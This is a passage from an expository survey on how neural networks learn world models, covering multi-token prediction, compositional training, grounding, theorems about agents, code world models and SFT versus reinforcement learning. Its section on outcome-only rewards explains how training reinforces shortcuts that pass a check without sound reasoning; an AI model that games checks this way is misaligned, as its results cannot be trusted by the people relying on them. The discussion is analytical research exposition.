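With $k = 2$, a network at node 7 has to predict both 31 and 88 before it receives 31. Node 88 is two look-ups back from the goal and node 31 is three, so the extra loss term adds a gradient for learning a shorter search. Ordinary training can also shape earlier activations through pre-caching, and *Your LLM Knows the Future* (2025) reports that ordinary language models contain a lot of information about later tokens. But in ordinary training, the network has already received 31 when it predicts 88.

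*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) analyses a two-layer transformer on a star graph with two arms of two nodes each. With multi-token prediction, a second output has to predict the goal, which is always next to last in the prompt, so its gradient trains the first layer to attend to that position. The second layer can then find the goal in the list of connections and retrieve the node before it. With next-token prediction alone, the first layer's gradient passes through an untrained second layer that averages over all positions, and it pushes the first layer's attention away from the goal because the right answer is never at that position. The proof can separate the gradients in this way because it assumes that the second output reads only from the first layer. Attention patterns in a larger, standard transformer looked similar.

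On graphs with two arms of four nodes, predicting two tokens gave 100% accuracy with half a million training examples, while next-token prediction stayed at 50%. Multi-token prediction also helped in most settings when the graph branched at every node. Following connections doesn't give the answer on those graphs, so multi-token prediction does more than remove that shortcut. Huang and colleagues also tested two other planning tasks. In Countdown, where a model combines given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose from 60% with next-token prediction to 65% when predicting seven tokens. In 3-SAT, where the model chooses true or false for each variable to satisfy a list of conditions, accuracy rose from 10% to 87%.

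Gains on ordinary language were much smaller. When Gloeckle and colleagues trained models with seven billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of text, predicting two tokens made no difference on standard question-answering and common-sense tests, and predicting four slightly worsened the results. Both versions improved summaries a little.

Looking further ahead can also blur the difference between a possible step and an impossible one. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, show this with two paths, A to C to E and B to D to E. Let $b_C$ and $b_D$ be the strengths with which a small linear network predicts C and D as the next step from A, and let $t_C$ and $t_D$ be the strengths with which it predicts E from C and D. Its two-step score for E is

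$$t_C b_C + t_D b_D.$$

Raising $b_D$ increases this score just as raising $b_C$ does, even though no path leads from A to D. The two-step loss therefore strengthens a step that never occurs in the data. In larger transformers that planned routes through a random graph, predicting four tokens lowered the total probability assigned to legal steps from 99.5% to 98.5%.

The results were also mixed on a test that Vafa and colleagues built in 2024 from Manhattan taxi rides. Predicting four tokens raised the accuracy of a probe for the taxi's current location from 92.6% to 96.4%. But the model was right less often when it treated a continuation as possible after only one of two routes, with accuracy falling from 35.7% to 29.8%. The share of routes that still reached the goal after random detours rose from 69.2% to 70.8%, a difference of about one standard error.

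Zhong and colleagues then added a loss that trains the network to predict the activations it will compute after receiving the true intermediate tokens. With eight tokens, this raised success after detours to 73.3%, but the model's precision in telling routes apart was still only 28.5%.

Other methods change the target or the training text. *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (2026) lists methods that predict the order of upcoming tokens or a summary of them. *Looking beyond the next token* (Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) kept next-token prediction but copied part of the later text to an earlier point, between special markers. In the star graph, a model might then have to predict 14 before 31. The gradient from 14 trains the network to do the first look-up back from the goal, because it has not yet received the nodes that lead from the start to 14.

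This raised accuracy on the five-arm graph from 20% to 100%, even when the model wrote only the ordinary path at test time. On a graph with two arms and paths of ten nodes, accuracy stayed near 50%, but it reached 91% when the model first wrote a later part of the path as a subgoal.

### The same paths with one state hidden

In the star graph, a network can follow connections without learning to search for the goal. In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) tested whether networks can learn a general rule from individual facts and apply it to facts missing from the training data. Their worlds had 1,024 states and a few actions. Taking an action in a given state always led to the same next state. In one world, "left" and "right" undo each other, so if "left" leads from state 2 to state 1, "right" must lead from 1 to 2.

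The networks trained on 95% of these transitions and never saw the other 5%, which followed from the rest and the rule. Each training example was usually a path of two transitions,

$$s_0 \xrightarrow{a_0} s_1 \xrightarrow{a_1} s_2.$$

Next-state training and compositional training use the same paths, and both require the network to predict $s_1$ and $s_2$. They differ only in the input for predicting $s_2$. Next-state training gives the network $s_0$, $a_0$, $s_1$ and $a_1$, while compositional training leaves out $s_1$.

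With next-state training, the networks learned every transition in the training data but did no better than chance on the missing ones. This was true for three kinds of rule: actions that undo each other, actions that give the same result in either order, and two actions that together equal a third. Compositional training averaged 96% accuracy across these rules, with similar results for transformers, recurrent networks and state-space models. In the world with "left" and "right", next-state training still failed with a network 17 times as large, eight times as many states and twice as many training steps. Compositional training reached 97% with the larger network and world.

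The networks trained on next states did generalize when two actions always did the same thing. In the other worlds, 64% of their wrong predictions were the state that a different action would have led to from the same starting state, although the training data showed almost everywhere that the actions had different results. With compositional training, 36% of the wrong predictions were of this kind.

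A network that receives $s_1$ can store each transition separately. If $s_1$ is hidden, the network has to compute it in a form it can apply the second action to. This probably encourages it to encode states and actions in a way that works across many transitions. A network can therefore learn different things from the same facts, depending on which parts of the calculation it can skip and still lower the loss.

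Training the network to predict the steps hidden from its input probably matters too. GPT-2 Large solved the star graph when the path was hidden from its input but kept as a target, and failed when the first node was the only target. Showing intermediate steps is not always harmful, because a reversed path in the star graph takes the network through the look-ups it needs to learn.

Compositional training did not work for every rule. In some worlds, repeating an action three, four or five times led back to the starting state. Networks never used this rule to infer the missing transitions, even when the training paths were long enough to contain a full cycle. Generalization was also slow. In the world with "left" and "right", transformers learned all the training transitions in 1,200 steps but took 16,000 to get half of the missing ones right.

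### When one inference depends on another

All the missing transitions in those experiments followed directly from the training data. Detkov and Thomson then tested transitions that depended on other missing ones. Suppose "forward" and "right" give the same result in either order. If "forward" leads from state 1 to state 0, "right" leads from 0 to 2, and "right" leads from 1 to 3, then "forward" must lead from 3 to 2. If one of the first three transitions is also missing, the network has to infer that one first. Proof depth is the smallest number of rounds of inference needed to derive a transition.

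Transformers trained compositionally on two-step paths got 95% of transitions right at proof depth 1, 49% at depth 2, 15% at depth 3 and 5% at depth 4. From depth 5 onwards, they did no better than chance. Training on four-step paths raised accuracy at depth 2 to 95%, but accuracy at greater depths levelled off at roughly 20%. The number of training steps was the same, but longer paths contain more transitions, so part of the gain could come from training on more transitions.

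The networks also learned transitions with lower proof depth first. When trained on four-step paths, transformers reached half their final accuracy after about 26,000 training steps at depth 1, 50,000 at depth 2, 102,000 at depth 3 and 236,000 at depth 4. Across the networks trained on paths of two to four steps, only 3% of correct inferences came before the network had correctly inferred the transitions they depended on. In a comparison that shuffled these dependencies but kept the timing, the figure was 11%. This is consistent with the network using earlier inferences to make later ones, though it does not show how the network does this.

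### Rooms, relatives and the reversal curse

Detkov and Thomson also trained transformers on images from a simulated 3D building. An agent moved forward, back, left and right, and the network had to predict what the agent would see next. Furniture and walls sometimes blocked a move, so the tests used places where the rules of movement held. The table gives accuracy on missing transitions. The pixel-shift baseline shifts the previous image.

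| Method | Moves that undo each other | Moves in either order |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel shift | 41% | 44% |
| Intermediate image shown | 50% | 51% |
| Intermediate image hidden | 83% | 93% |

When the network predicted a label for each place instead of an image, visual similarity no longer helped. Accuracy fell to chance when the intermediate state was shown, but was 94% and 98% when it was hidden.

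For language, they fine-tuned pretrained models with 270 million to 4 billion weights on facts about 512 renamed people. One set of sentences named the person in the middle, as in "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera". The other left that person out, as in "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". Both sets also included sentences with a single relation. The models then had to complete facts that the training text never stated.

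When the training sentences named the middle person, average accuracy was about 1% both for reversing "predecessor" and "successor" and for inferring grandparents. When they left that person out, it rose to 45% for the reversals and 73% for grandparents. Part of this gain may come from an easier task, because "Dana's parent's parent is Vera" already links the two people in the missing fact "Dana's grandparent is Vera". In the artificial worlds, removing the paths that gave such links lowered accuracy from 92% to 50%, while accuracy with next-state training stayed at zero. The targets also differ, since only two-relation sentences that name the middle person make the model predict that person.

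These results bear on what Berglund and colleagues called the reversal curse in 2024. They found that language models trained on statements of the form "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". For instance, a model trained on "Tom's parent is Mary" does not learn that Mary's child is Tom. One likely reason is that the model receives "Tom" before "Mary", so the next-token loss on this sentence requires it to predict "Mary" from "Tom" but never "Tom" from "Mary".

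Leaving out the middle person helped the models reverse "predecessor" and "successor", but neither set of sentences taught them to infer a child from a parent. A parent can have several children, so a question about a parent's child can have several right answers. In artificial family trees where everyone had exactly one child, compositional training gave 99% accuracy. A 10% chance of a second child reduced this to 63%, and a 50% chance to 13%. Parents in the language experiment had 2.5 children on average, which may explain why the models failed.

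## Does practice on real tasks give deeper understanding?

In Detkov and Thomson's simulated building, the network predicted what an agent would see after each move, but it never had to choose a move or reach a goal. Many people suspect that understanding requires practice at choosing actions and reaching goals, and they often call what is missing "grounding", a word that covers at least three things.

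- Sensory input means receiving images, sounds or other measurements as well as text.
- The ability to act means choosing something that changes what happens next.
- Feedback from consequences means that training depends on what followed an action, such as a new observation, an error message or a score.

A system can have one of these without the others. A model that learns from videos has sensory input but can't act, while an agent that writes programs can act and receive error messages but has no sensory input. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) distinguishes passive models, which learn what usually happens next, from action-conditioned models, which learn how an environment responds to actions. An action-conditioned model can learn from recordings of someone else's actions, as in the simulated building.

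### Moving the barometer's needle

Suppose it rains on 80% of days with low air pressure and 10% of days with high pressure, and a barometer's needle always shows the pressure correctly. A network that receives only the needle's position should predict an 80% chance of rain when the needle is low and 10% when it is high. These predictions would be just as accurate if the needle's position caused the rain.

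Now suppose someone sets the needle at random. The chance of rain is 45% wherever the needle points, because half the days still have low pressure. The table compares two networks that have information about when someone has moved the needle but model different causes of rain. The loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the weather that followed.

| Assumed cause of rain | Loss on ordinary days | Loss when someone sets the needle |
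|---|---|---|
| Needle | 0.413 | 1.040 |
| Air pressure | 0.413 | 0.688 |

More data from ordinary days would not separate the two. Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that a learner generally cannot tell from a correlation between two variables which one causes the other without making further assumptions.

Moving the needle by hand helps here because it breaks the link between the needle and the pressure, but only if the choice of when to move it doesn't depend on the pressure. If someone sets the needle low whenever her knee aches before a storm, the correlation returns, and a record of her actions is as misleading as a record of days when nobody touched the needle.

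A network also doesn't need to move the needle itself, because it could learn the same thing from a written report of the experiment. Zhu notes that language models' training text contains many descriptions of actions and their consequences. Predicting the next token of such text can therefore train a model to predict the effects of actions.

### Can text alone supply meaning?

Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning, which they define as a relation between words and something outside language. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which replies usually follow which messages, and later answers in place of one of the islanders. It manages small talk, but when the other islander faces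 an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, it has no useful answer because it has never connected the words with bears or sticks.

This argument is partly about reference, the connection between the word "bear" and actual bears. It also includes the testable prediction that a system without this connection will fail in new situations.

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared how language models arrange colour words with how the colours are arranged in CIELAB, a colour space in which distances approximate how different two colours look to people. The two arrangements corresponded significantly, and the match was better for warm colours than for cool ones. A model can therefore learn something about which colours look alike from text alone. But text alone does not connect the word "orange" with any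 particular light, so the result is little evidence about whether models learn what colour words refer to.

As with the maps that researchers decode from language models, some of this structure may already be present in counts of which words occur near each other.

In *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025) tested a more demanding kind of structure, using artificial worlds whose rules they knew exactly. In STRIPS, a standard way of describing planning problems, a state is a set of true facts. Each action requires certain facts to be true, and makes some facts true and others false. For example, "unlock" might make a door unlocked, "lock" might make it locked again, and "enter" might require it to be unlocked. The sequence "unlock, enter" is then possible, but "unlock, lock, enter" is not.

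The researchers trained transformers to tell possible sequences of action names from impossible ones, without showing them any states. To judge an action, a network has to find the most recent action that affected each fact it requires. One of their designs had a separate attention head for every hidden fact. The other was close to a standard transformer, but used stick-breaking attention, which favours the latest relevant item. If $S_{ij}$ is a score between 0 and 1 for how relevant item $j$ is to item $i$, the weight on item $j$ is

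$$S_{ij}\prod_{k=j+1}^{i-1}(1 - S_{ik}).$$

For example, if an older item scores 0.9 and a newer one scores 0.8, the newer item gets a weight of 0.8 and the older one gets only $0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18$.

In tests on five planning domains, both designs produced models that ordinary planning software could use to reach new goals from new starting states. The near-standard transformer was easier to train and needed less data. Transformers with ordinary attention did not generalize to long sequences, but rules extracted from one trained on shorter sequences did.

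So a network can learn how a world works from sequences of arbitrary names, well enough for a planner to use what it learned. But the training data were much more helpful than ordinary text. The sequences came from random walks, so no actor's motives linked the actions, and the researchers labelled the impossible ones. The network again doesn't learn what the names refer to, because it would learn exactly the same thing if they described a box instead of a door.

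Pictures or sounds may still add something. To measure how much, researchers would need to train two models of the same size on the same text and give only one of them the pictures or sounds, because differences in size or text can also change the scores.

### What robust decisions reveal

Two theorems from researchers at Google DeepMind show what an agent must know in order to succeed. Richens and Everitt consider an agent that makes one decision and faces known changes to its environment, such as someone moving the needle. If the agent decides optimally under every such change and every random mixture of them, one can deduce from its decisions the causal relations among all the variables that affect the outcome.

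The barometer can illustrate how. Suppose an agent should take an umbrella exactly when the chance of rain is above 50%, and it can see neither the sky nor the needle. It learns that a machine will force rain with probability $q$, and that otherwise someone will set the needle to low. The chance of rain is then

$$q + (1-q)p,$$

where $p$ is the chance of rain after someone sets the needle to low. An agent that knows the needle has no effect uses $p = 0.45$ and starts taking the umbrella when $q$ exceeds $1/11$, or about 0.09. An agent that thinks the needle brings rain uses $p = 0.8$ and takes the umbrella even when $q$ is zero. An observer can therefore calculate what the agent expects from the points at which its decision changes.

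The result also holds approximately for agents that are slightly worse than optimal, though weak causal links may then be impossible to detect. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to make good decisions after these changes. The only exceptions are in finely tuned environments.

The theorem relies on strong assumptions. The agent has to cope with changes to every variable in the environment, while most practical tests cover only a few. Its decision also must not affect the environment, so the theorem applies to a classifier that labels cows but not to a robot that moves them.

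### What success at many goals reveals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, studied agents whose actions do affect the environment. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, that the chances of moving between states never change, and that the agent sees the full state. The agent receives goals made of up to $n$ sub-goals to be completed in order, and for every such goal it succeeds at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent.

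Such an agent's choices carry information about its environment. Suppose a sticky door opens on 30% of attempts, and the agent must press one of two buttons. The left button succeeds if the door opens at most $k$ times in the next ten attempts, and the right button succeeds if it opens more than $k$ times. The chance of at most two openings is 38%, and the chance of at most three is 65%. The best agent therefore presses the right button when $k = 2$ and the left button when $k = 3$, which suggests that the door opens about three times in ten. At $k = 2$, the left button would succeed 38% of the time and the right button 62%, so any agent with $\delta$ below about 0.38 has to press the right button.

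If $P$ is the true probability that an action leads to a particular next state, and $\hat P$ is the estimate from the agent's choices, the theorem states that

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With $P = 0.3$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.23 for goals with ten sub-goals and 0.022 for goals with a thousand. An agent that achieves long enough goals must therefore know the probabilities accurately, even if it often fails. The agent can know much less about rare events. For a probability of 0.01, the bound with a thousand sub-goals is 0.0047, nearly half the true value.

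The theorem does not extend to agents that optimise only for the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect success at immediate goals reveals nothing about how likely an action is to work, because such an agent can pick the action most likely to work without estimating that likelihood.

They also tested the idea in randomly generated environments with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption of success at every goal. The probability estimates still had a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. The assumption is therefore stricter than it needs to be, at least in small environments.

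In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extends the result to randomized agents and to agents that see only part of the state. For randomized agents, the estimates are less accurate and $\delta$ must be below one half. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to handle only goals with two alternative ways to succeed, which are far fewer than all the goals of the same length.

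These theorems are about what someone could work out from an agent's choices. Richens and colleagues state that their result does not show that the agent uses a world model to plan. An enormous table with the best action for every state and goal would satisfy the theorem, much as a table of move sequences can predict every board in noughts and crosses. To explain why a real network would learn a compact model instead, we have to look at its training and its limited size.

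The theorems also don't establish whether practice will produce a successful agent. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent can't learn a causal model if its training data don't determine one, regardless of what its training rewards.

### Knowing only the parts a task needs

An agent that practises one task may need to know very little about its environment. A delivery robot that always takes the same corridor can succeed without knowing what happens when it pushes the doors along the way. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this point in *World Models in Pieces*, for agents whose action depends only on the current state and the goal. Whatever standard of success is set, such an agent will fall below it on some long enough goal, unless the agent is optimal.

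If an agent's success rate on one step is 99% of the best possible, its success rate on a goal that requires that step 69 times in a row is less than half of the best possible, because the small shortfall compounds with each repetition.

Lu and colleagues therefore examine one transition at a time. They use goals whose best possible success rate depends on the probability of that transition and no other. If an agent does well on these goals, then

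$$|\hat P - P| \le \frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}P(1-P).$$

The table compares this limit with the one from Richens and colleagues for $P = 0.3$ and $\delta = 0.1$.

| Sub-goals | Success at all goals (Richens and colleagues) | Success at goals about one transition (Lu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.228 | 0.083 |
| 100 | 0.069 | 0.032 |
| 1,000 | 0.022 | 0.027 |

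The newer limit is tighter for short goals, but it stops improving for long ones because its second term doesn't shrink. The procedure for certifying a transition also requires the true probability as an input, so researchers can use it to check an agent against an environment they already understand, but not to discover the rules of an unknown one.

Lu and colleagues give the example of web tasks, where success often depends on a single step such as logging in. An agent must handle that step to complete the task, but it can be completely wrong about the rest of the site. Narrow practice never penalises errors about parts of the world that the task doesn't involve, so it leaves the same gap as training on photographs in which cows always stand on grass.

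### Training on what programs do

Developers can also train a language model directly on the consequences of actions. *CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) describes Code World Model, a model with 32 billion weights that was trained this way. Part of its training data recorded Python programs as they ran, with each line of code followed by the values of the variables after that line. If a function receives $x = 3$ and its next line is $y = x + 1$, the model has to predict that $y$ becomes 4. Ordinary program text rarely states such values, so a model can often predict the text without calculating them.

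The team collected these traces from more than 120 million functions. It also gathered three million records of software agents fixing bugs and adding missing code, including the computer's response to each command.

To measure the effect of each kind of data, the team trained smaller models with eight billion weights. All started from the same pretraining on six trillion tokens, and each then trained on another trillion tokens with a different mixture of data. Each row of the table adds one kind of data to the row above. The first two scores are for predicting a short program's output and for finding an input that gives a stated output. The third is for fixing real software in SWE-bench Verified, and the team measured it after a further round of supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

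| Training mixture | Output | Input | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic mixture | 45.4% | 44.1% | 14.6% |
| Plus code changes from GitHub | 44.6% | 45.8% | 18.6% |
| Plus program traces | 73.9% | 51.5% | 18.4% |
| Plus agent records | 74.5% | 54.8% | 22.1% |

Training on traces made models much better at predicting outputs, which is close to what the traces teach directly. It helped less with finding inputs and not at all with repairing software. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so extra training does not explain this difference.

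Training on the agent records improved the smaller model's software repair, but the improvement could have come from imitating good actions rather than learning about consequences. Much larger models had produced the records, and the training loss covered those models' actions as well as the computer's responses. It is also unclear whether the traces made the agent records more useful, because none of the four mixtures included agent records without traces.

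*Debugging code world models* (Rahmani, 2026) examines where the full-sized model fails. One test combined simple functions that change strings of text, for example by adding a prefix or rotating the characters. The model applied single functions correctly 95.3% of the time on average. If its mistakes were independent, it would get about 79% of five-function combinations right, but it got only 25%. With numbers, lists and other types of data, it solved all the five-function programs, although there were only ten for each type.

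Rahmani attributes the problem to how the text is split into tokens. The characters "-." form a single token on their own, but that token doesn't appear in "a-.-.b", so the model can fail to find them there. Rewriting the programs to make intermediate values explicit raised accuracy on five-function combinations only from 25% to 28%, which suggests that hidden steps were not the main difficulty. As with the orbit transformers, the input format limited what the network could do with a rule.

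Rahmani also asked the model to track five variables as a program repeatedly swapped their values. Accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps, even though the model wrote out every state. Most failures started when it wrote the wrong next command. When he supplied the correct command each time, the model was still 90% accurate at 128 steps. Wang, Hu and colleagues' language model may have lost track of its position in long sequences in the same way.

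### Learning from an agent's own attempts

A model trained on traces and other agents' records never chooses the actions itself. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) describes two ways for a language agent to learn from its own actions without a reward. In the first, the agent tries actions it proposes and trains to predict the states that follow. In the second, it compares its behaviour with an expert's and learns from its poorer decisions.

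Trying alternatives matters because expert demonstrations mostly show the results of good choices. An agent trained only on them may be unable to tell which actions were necessary.

But an agent's own experience can be lopsided too. In *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025), an agent describes the current state and predicts the next one while it reasons. The researchers replace its descriptions with the true states, fine-tune it on the result, and then train it further on task success. They acknowledge that the predictions learned this way depend on how the agent that collected the data behaved. If that agent opens a drawer only when it has reason to expect a key inside, it may wrongly learn that drawers usually contain keys.

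Some evidence suggests that learning to predict consequences improves later performance. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) adds a stage in which agents learn to predict the next state, before ordinary reinforcement learning on task success. Agents with both stages scored higher than agents trained on task success alone, by 6.9 points on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, and by 5.7 points on τ² Bench, which simulates customer service. But the extra stage also meant more training, so crediting the gains to prediction itself would require giving the other group equally long training in the same environments. Higher scores on these tasks also don't show that the knowledge transfers to different ones.

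*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to predict an environment's next state after an action, then tested whether the training transferred to other tasks. During training the model answered in a single turn and used no tools, and it had no fine-tuning afterwards. Its scores still rose by 11.3 points on Claw-Eval and 9.7 on QwenClawBench, two agent benchmarks from domains absent from the training, and by 9.0 points on BFCL v4, which tests calling software functions.

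This is the most direct evidence here that predicting consequences can help an agent choose actions in new domains. *Qwen-AgentWorld* attributes the gains to the model learning to simulate the result of an action before choosing it. Alternatively, reinforcement learning on any demanding reasoning task might have produced the gains by making the model more careful. Training the same starting model on an unrelated task for equally long would help distinguish these explanations.

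An agent with access to good predictions may not benefit from them. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) tested agents that handle images and text, giving them a separate world model to consult. The agents generally did worse when told to consult it before every action than when they could choose whether to use it. Even when told to use it, GPT-5 sometimes went a whole episode without doing so. These results show that making predictions and acting on them are separate skills, though an agent may make better use of knowledge in its own weights.

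### Finding hidden rules by acting

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests whether an agent can learn the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments by acting in them without instructions. People can solve all of the environments. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026, revised in April), the best AI score when the benchmark was released was 0.50%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In July the foundation reported 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), it reported 62.7% for Astra on its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games.

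So current agents can discover many hidden rules that agents could not discover six months earlier. We can't tell from the scores which training method made the difference, because the models come from two companies and successive models can differ in size, data and several stages of training at once. A model could have learned to explore through its own attempts, from records of other agents, or from text about games and experiments. To separate these influences, researchers would have to start from one pretrained model and change only one stage of its training.

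A score can also depend partly on the harness, the software around the model. On the same day, with the same weights, Astra scored 99.9% with another harness, 37 points higher. That harness used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its input.

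## Reinforcement learning from checked answers

Some smaller experiments, unlike the ARC-AGI-3 comparisons, start from one model and vary only the last stage of training. Most compare supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In SFT, a model trains to reproduce example answers. In RLVR, the model writes its own attempts, and a program checks each result and gives it a numerical reward. A popular summary of this research is that SFT memorises and reinforcement learning generalises.

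### Copying answers and scoring attempts

Let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a model gives the whole answer $y$ to question $x$. SFT minimises $-\log \pi(y^* \mid x)$, where $y^*$ is the example answer, so each step moves the weights in the direction $\nabla \log \pi(y^* \mid x)$. Reinforcement learning maximises the average reward,

$$J = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x, y).$$

Because $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, the gradient of $J$ is

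$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x, y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right].$$

This is the policy gradient, which a training program estimates from a sample of attempts. SFT and reinforcement learning both use the term for the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make an answer more likely. SFT applies it to answers from other sources, always with a weight of 1, while reinforcement learning applies it to the model's own attempts and weights each one by its reward.

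In practice, the weight is usually an advantage, which measures how much better an attempt did than the others. In a common method called GRPO, the model makes several attempts at each question, and attempt $i$ has the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Suppose two of eight attempts are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. Each right answer has an advantage of $0.75/0.433 = 1.73$, and each wrong one has an advantage of $-0.58$.

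| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. In SFT, by contrast, an example answer gives a gradient even if the model would never have found that answer.

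### A lucky guess earns the same reward

Many checks cover only the final answer. Suppose the question is whether 91 is a prime number. In one attempt, the model finds that $91 = 7 \times 13$ and answers no. In another, it answers no because 9 isn't prime. Both attempts earn the same reward, so training makes both more likely.

Over many questions, the sound method earns more because the bad one sometimes fails. Suppose a model uses a method that is always right with probability $q$, and otherwise uses a shortcut that is right with probability $c$. Its average reward is $q + (1-q)c$. If a single adjustable number $\theta$ sets $q$ through $q = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, then

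$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = q(1-q)(1-c).$$

Because of the factor $1-c$, the pull towards the sound method weakens as the shortcut becomes more reliable. It disappears if the shortcut always passes the check, just as the loss could not separate cows from grass when the two always appeared together. Because of the factor $q$, the pull is also weak while the model rarely tries the sound method. With $q = 0.01$ and $c = 0.5$, the slope is about 0.005. An example answer that uses the sound method gives $\log q$ a slope of $1 - q = 0.99$, which is 200 times as large. SFT can therefore teach a method that the model hardly ever uses, but it will teach a shortcut just as readily if the examples contain one.

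### New card values and new directions

The slogan comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025). Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which accepts text and images, on two tasks. In the first, the model received four playing cards and had to write an equation that used each card's value once to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training. The test prompt gave their values as 11, 12 and 13, and every test hand contained at least one.

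In the second task, the model had to follow written directions through real streets, recognise landmarks and choose each move. It chose from compass directions such as "north" in training, and from "left", "right", "slightly left" and "slightly right" in testing. Both tasks had a text-only version and a version with images.

Chu and colleagues first trained the model with SFT so that it answered in the right format. From the same weights, they then continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using equal computation. In the card game, a correct equation earned 5 points. A legal equation with the wrong total lost 1 point, one with numbers that were not on the cards lost 2, and other illegal answers lost 3. In the street navigation task, a correct move earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1. The image versions also penalised misread cards and missed landmarks. After a mistake, the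 model received a message from the checker and could try again, with up to five tries in the card game and two in the navigation task.

| Test | Starting model | More SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New card values, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| New card values, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| New directions, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| New directions, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
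| Red cards after training on black | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Other cities after training on New York | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

The card scores are the share of hands the model solved within five tries. The scores for the new directions are the share of single moves that were right. Complete routes were much harder, and with images neither method finished more than 1% of them under the new directions. The last row counts complete routes, but there were only 18, so SFT lost one route and reinforcement learning gained eleven.

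Reinforcement learning did better in every row, though it added only 3 to 3.5 points under the new card values. The largest gap was in the text version of the street task, where the starting model already chose 80.8% of moves correctly with the new directions. More SFT destroyed that ability, while reinforcement learning improved it somewhat. The slogan therefore combines a claim about learning things that transfer with a claim about keeping earlier abilities.

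The reinforcement learning also depended on SFT. Without SFT, every run on the card game failed because the original model wrote long, rambling answers that the checker couldn't score. After too much SFT, reinforcement learning could not restore the model's ability to follow the new directions. Reinforcement learning also worked better with more tries per hand, gaining 6.0 points on the new card values with ten tries and 0.5 points with one, for the same amount of computation.

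### An instruction that never changed

Every training prompt in these experiments stated the same rule, so a model could ignore the rule without raising its loss. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this explained the failures of SFT. It used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The moves in Sokoban were always called "up", "down", "left" and "right" in training, but the test prompt renamed them, for example as 1, 2, 3 and 4.

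After SFT on answers alone, a Qwen model and a Llama model scored 0% with the new names. Lin and colleagues then kept the new names in the prompt but graded the answers by the old ones, and the models scored 93% and 90%. They could still solve the puzzles but had stopped following the instruction.

The researchers then named the four moves with random words in each training example, so a model had to read the prompt to answer correctly. They also tried example answers that included written reasoning. The table gives the Qwen model's success rates.

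| Training | Sokoban, new symbols | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, new values | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0% | 19% | 6% | 0% |
| Answers, varied prompts | 84% | 9% | 7% | 1% |
| Reasoning | 22% | 28% | 86% | 26% |
| Reasoning, varied prompts | 100% | 40% | 89% | 29% |
| Reinforcement learning | 55% | 10% | 80% | 22% |

Varied prompts largely solved the problem of renamed moves but not that of harder puzzles, where written reasoning improved results. Combining varied prompts with written reasoning beat reinforcement learning in nearly every test, although the Llama model did better on five cards with reinforcement learning (37% compared with 23%).

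However, the written reasoning came from another model that Lin and colleagues had trained on each task with reinforcement learning. They kept only its correct solutions, so a model trained with SFT could learn methods that reinforcement learning had already found or strengthened. They also chose each method's best checkpoint by its average score on these same tests, which probably makes all the scores a little too high.

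The fixed prompt can't explain the whole difference between the methods. When the rule in the prompt never changes, a model that ignores it gets as much reward as one that reads it, so reinforcement learning gave Chu and colleagues' models no extra reward for continuing to read it either.

### Longer training and better examples

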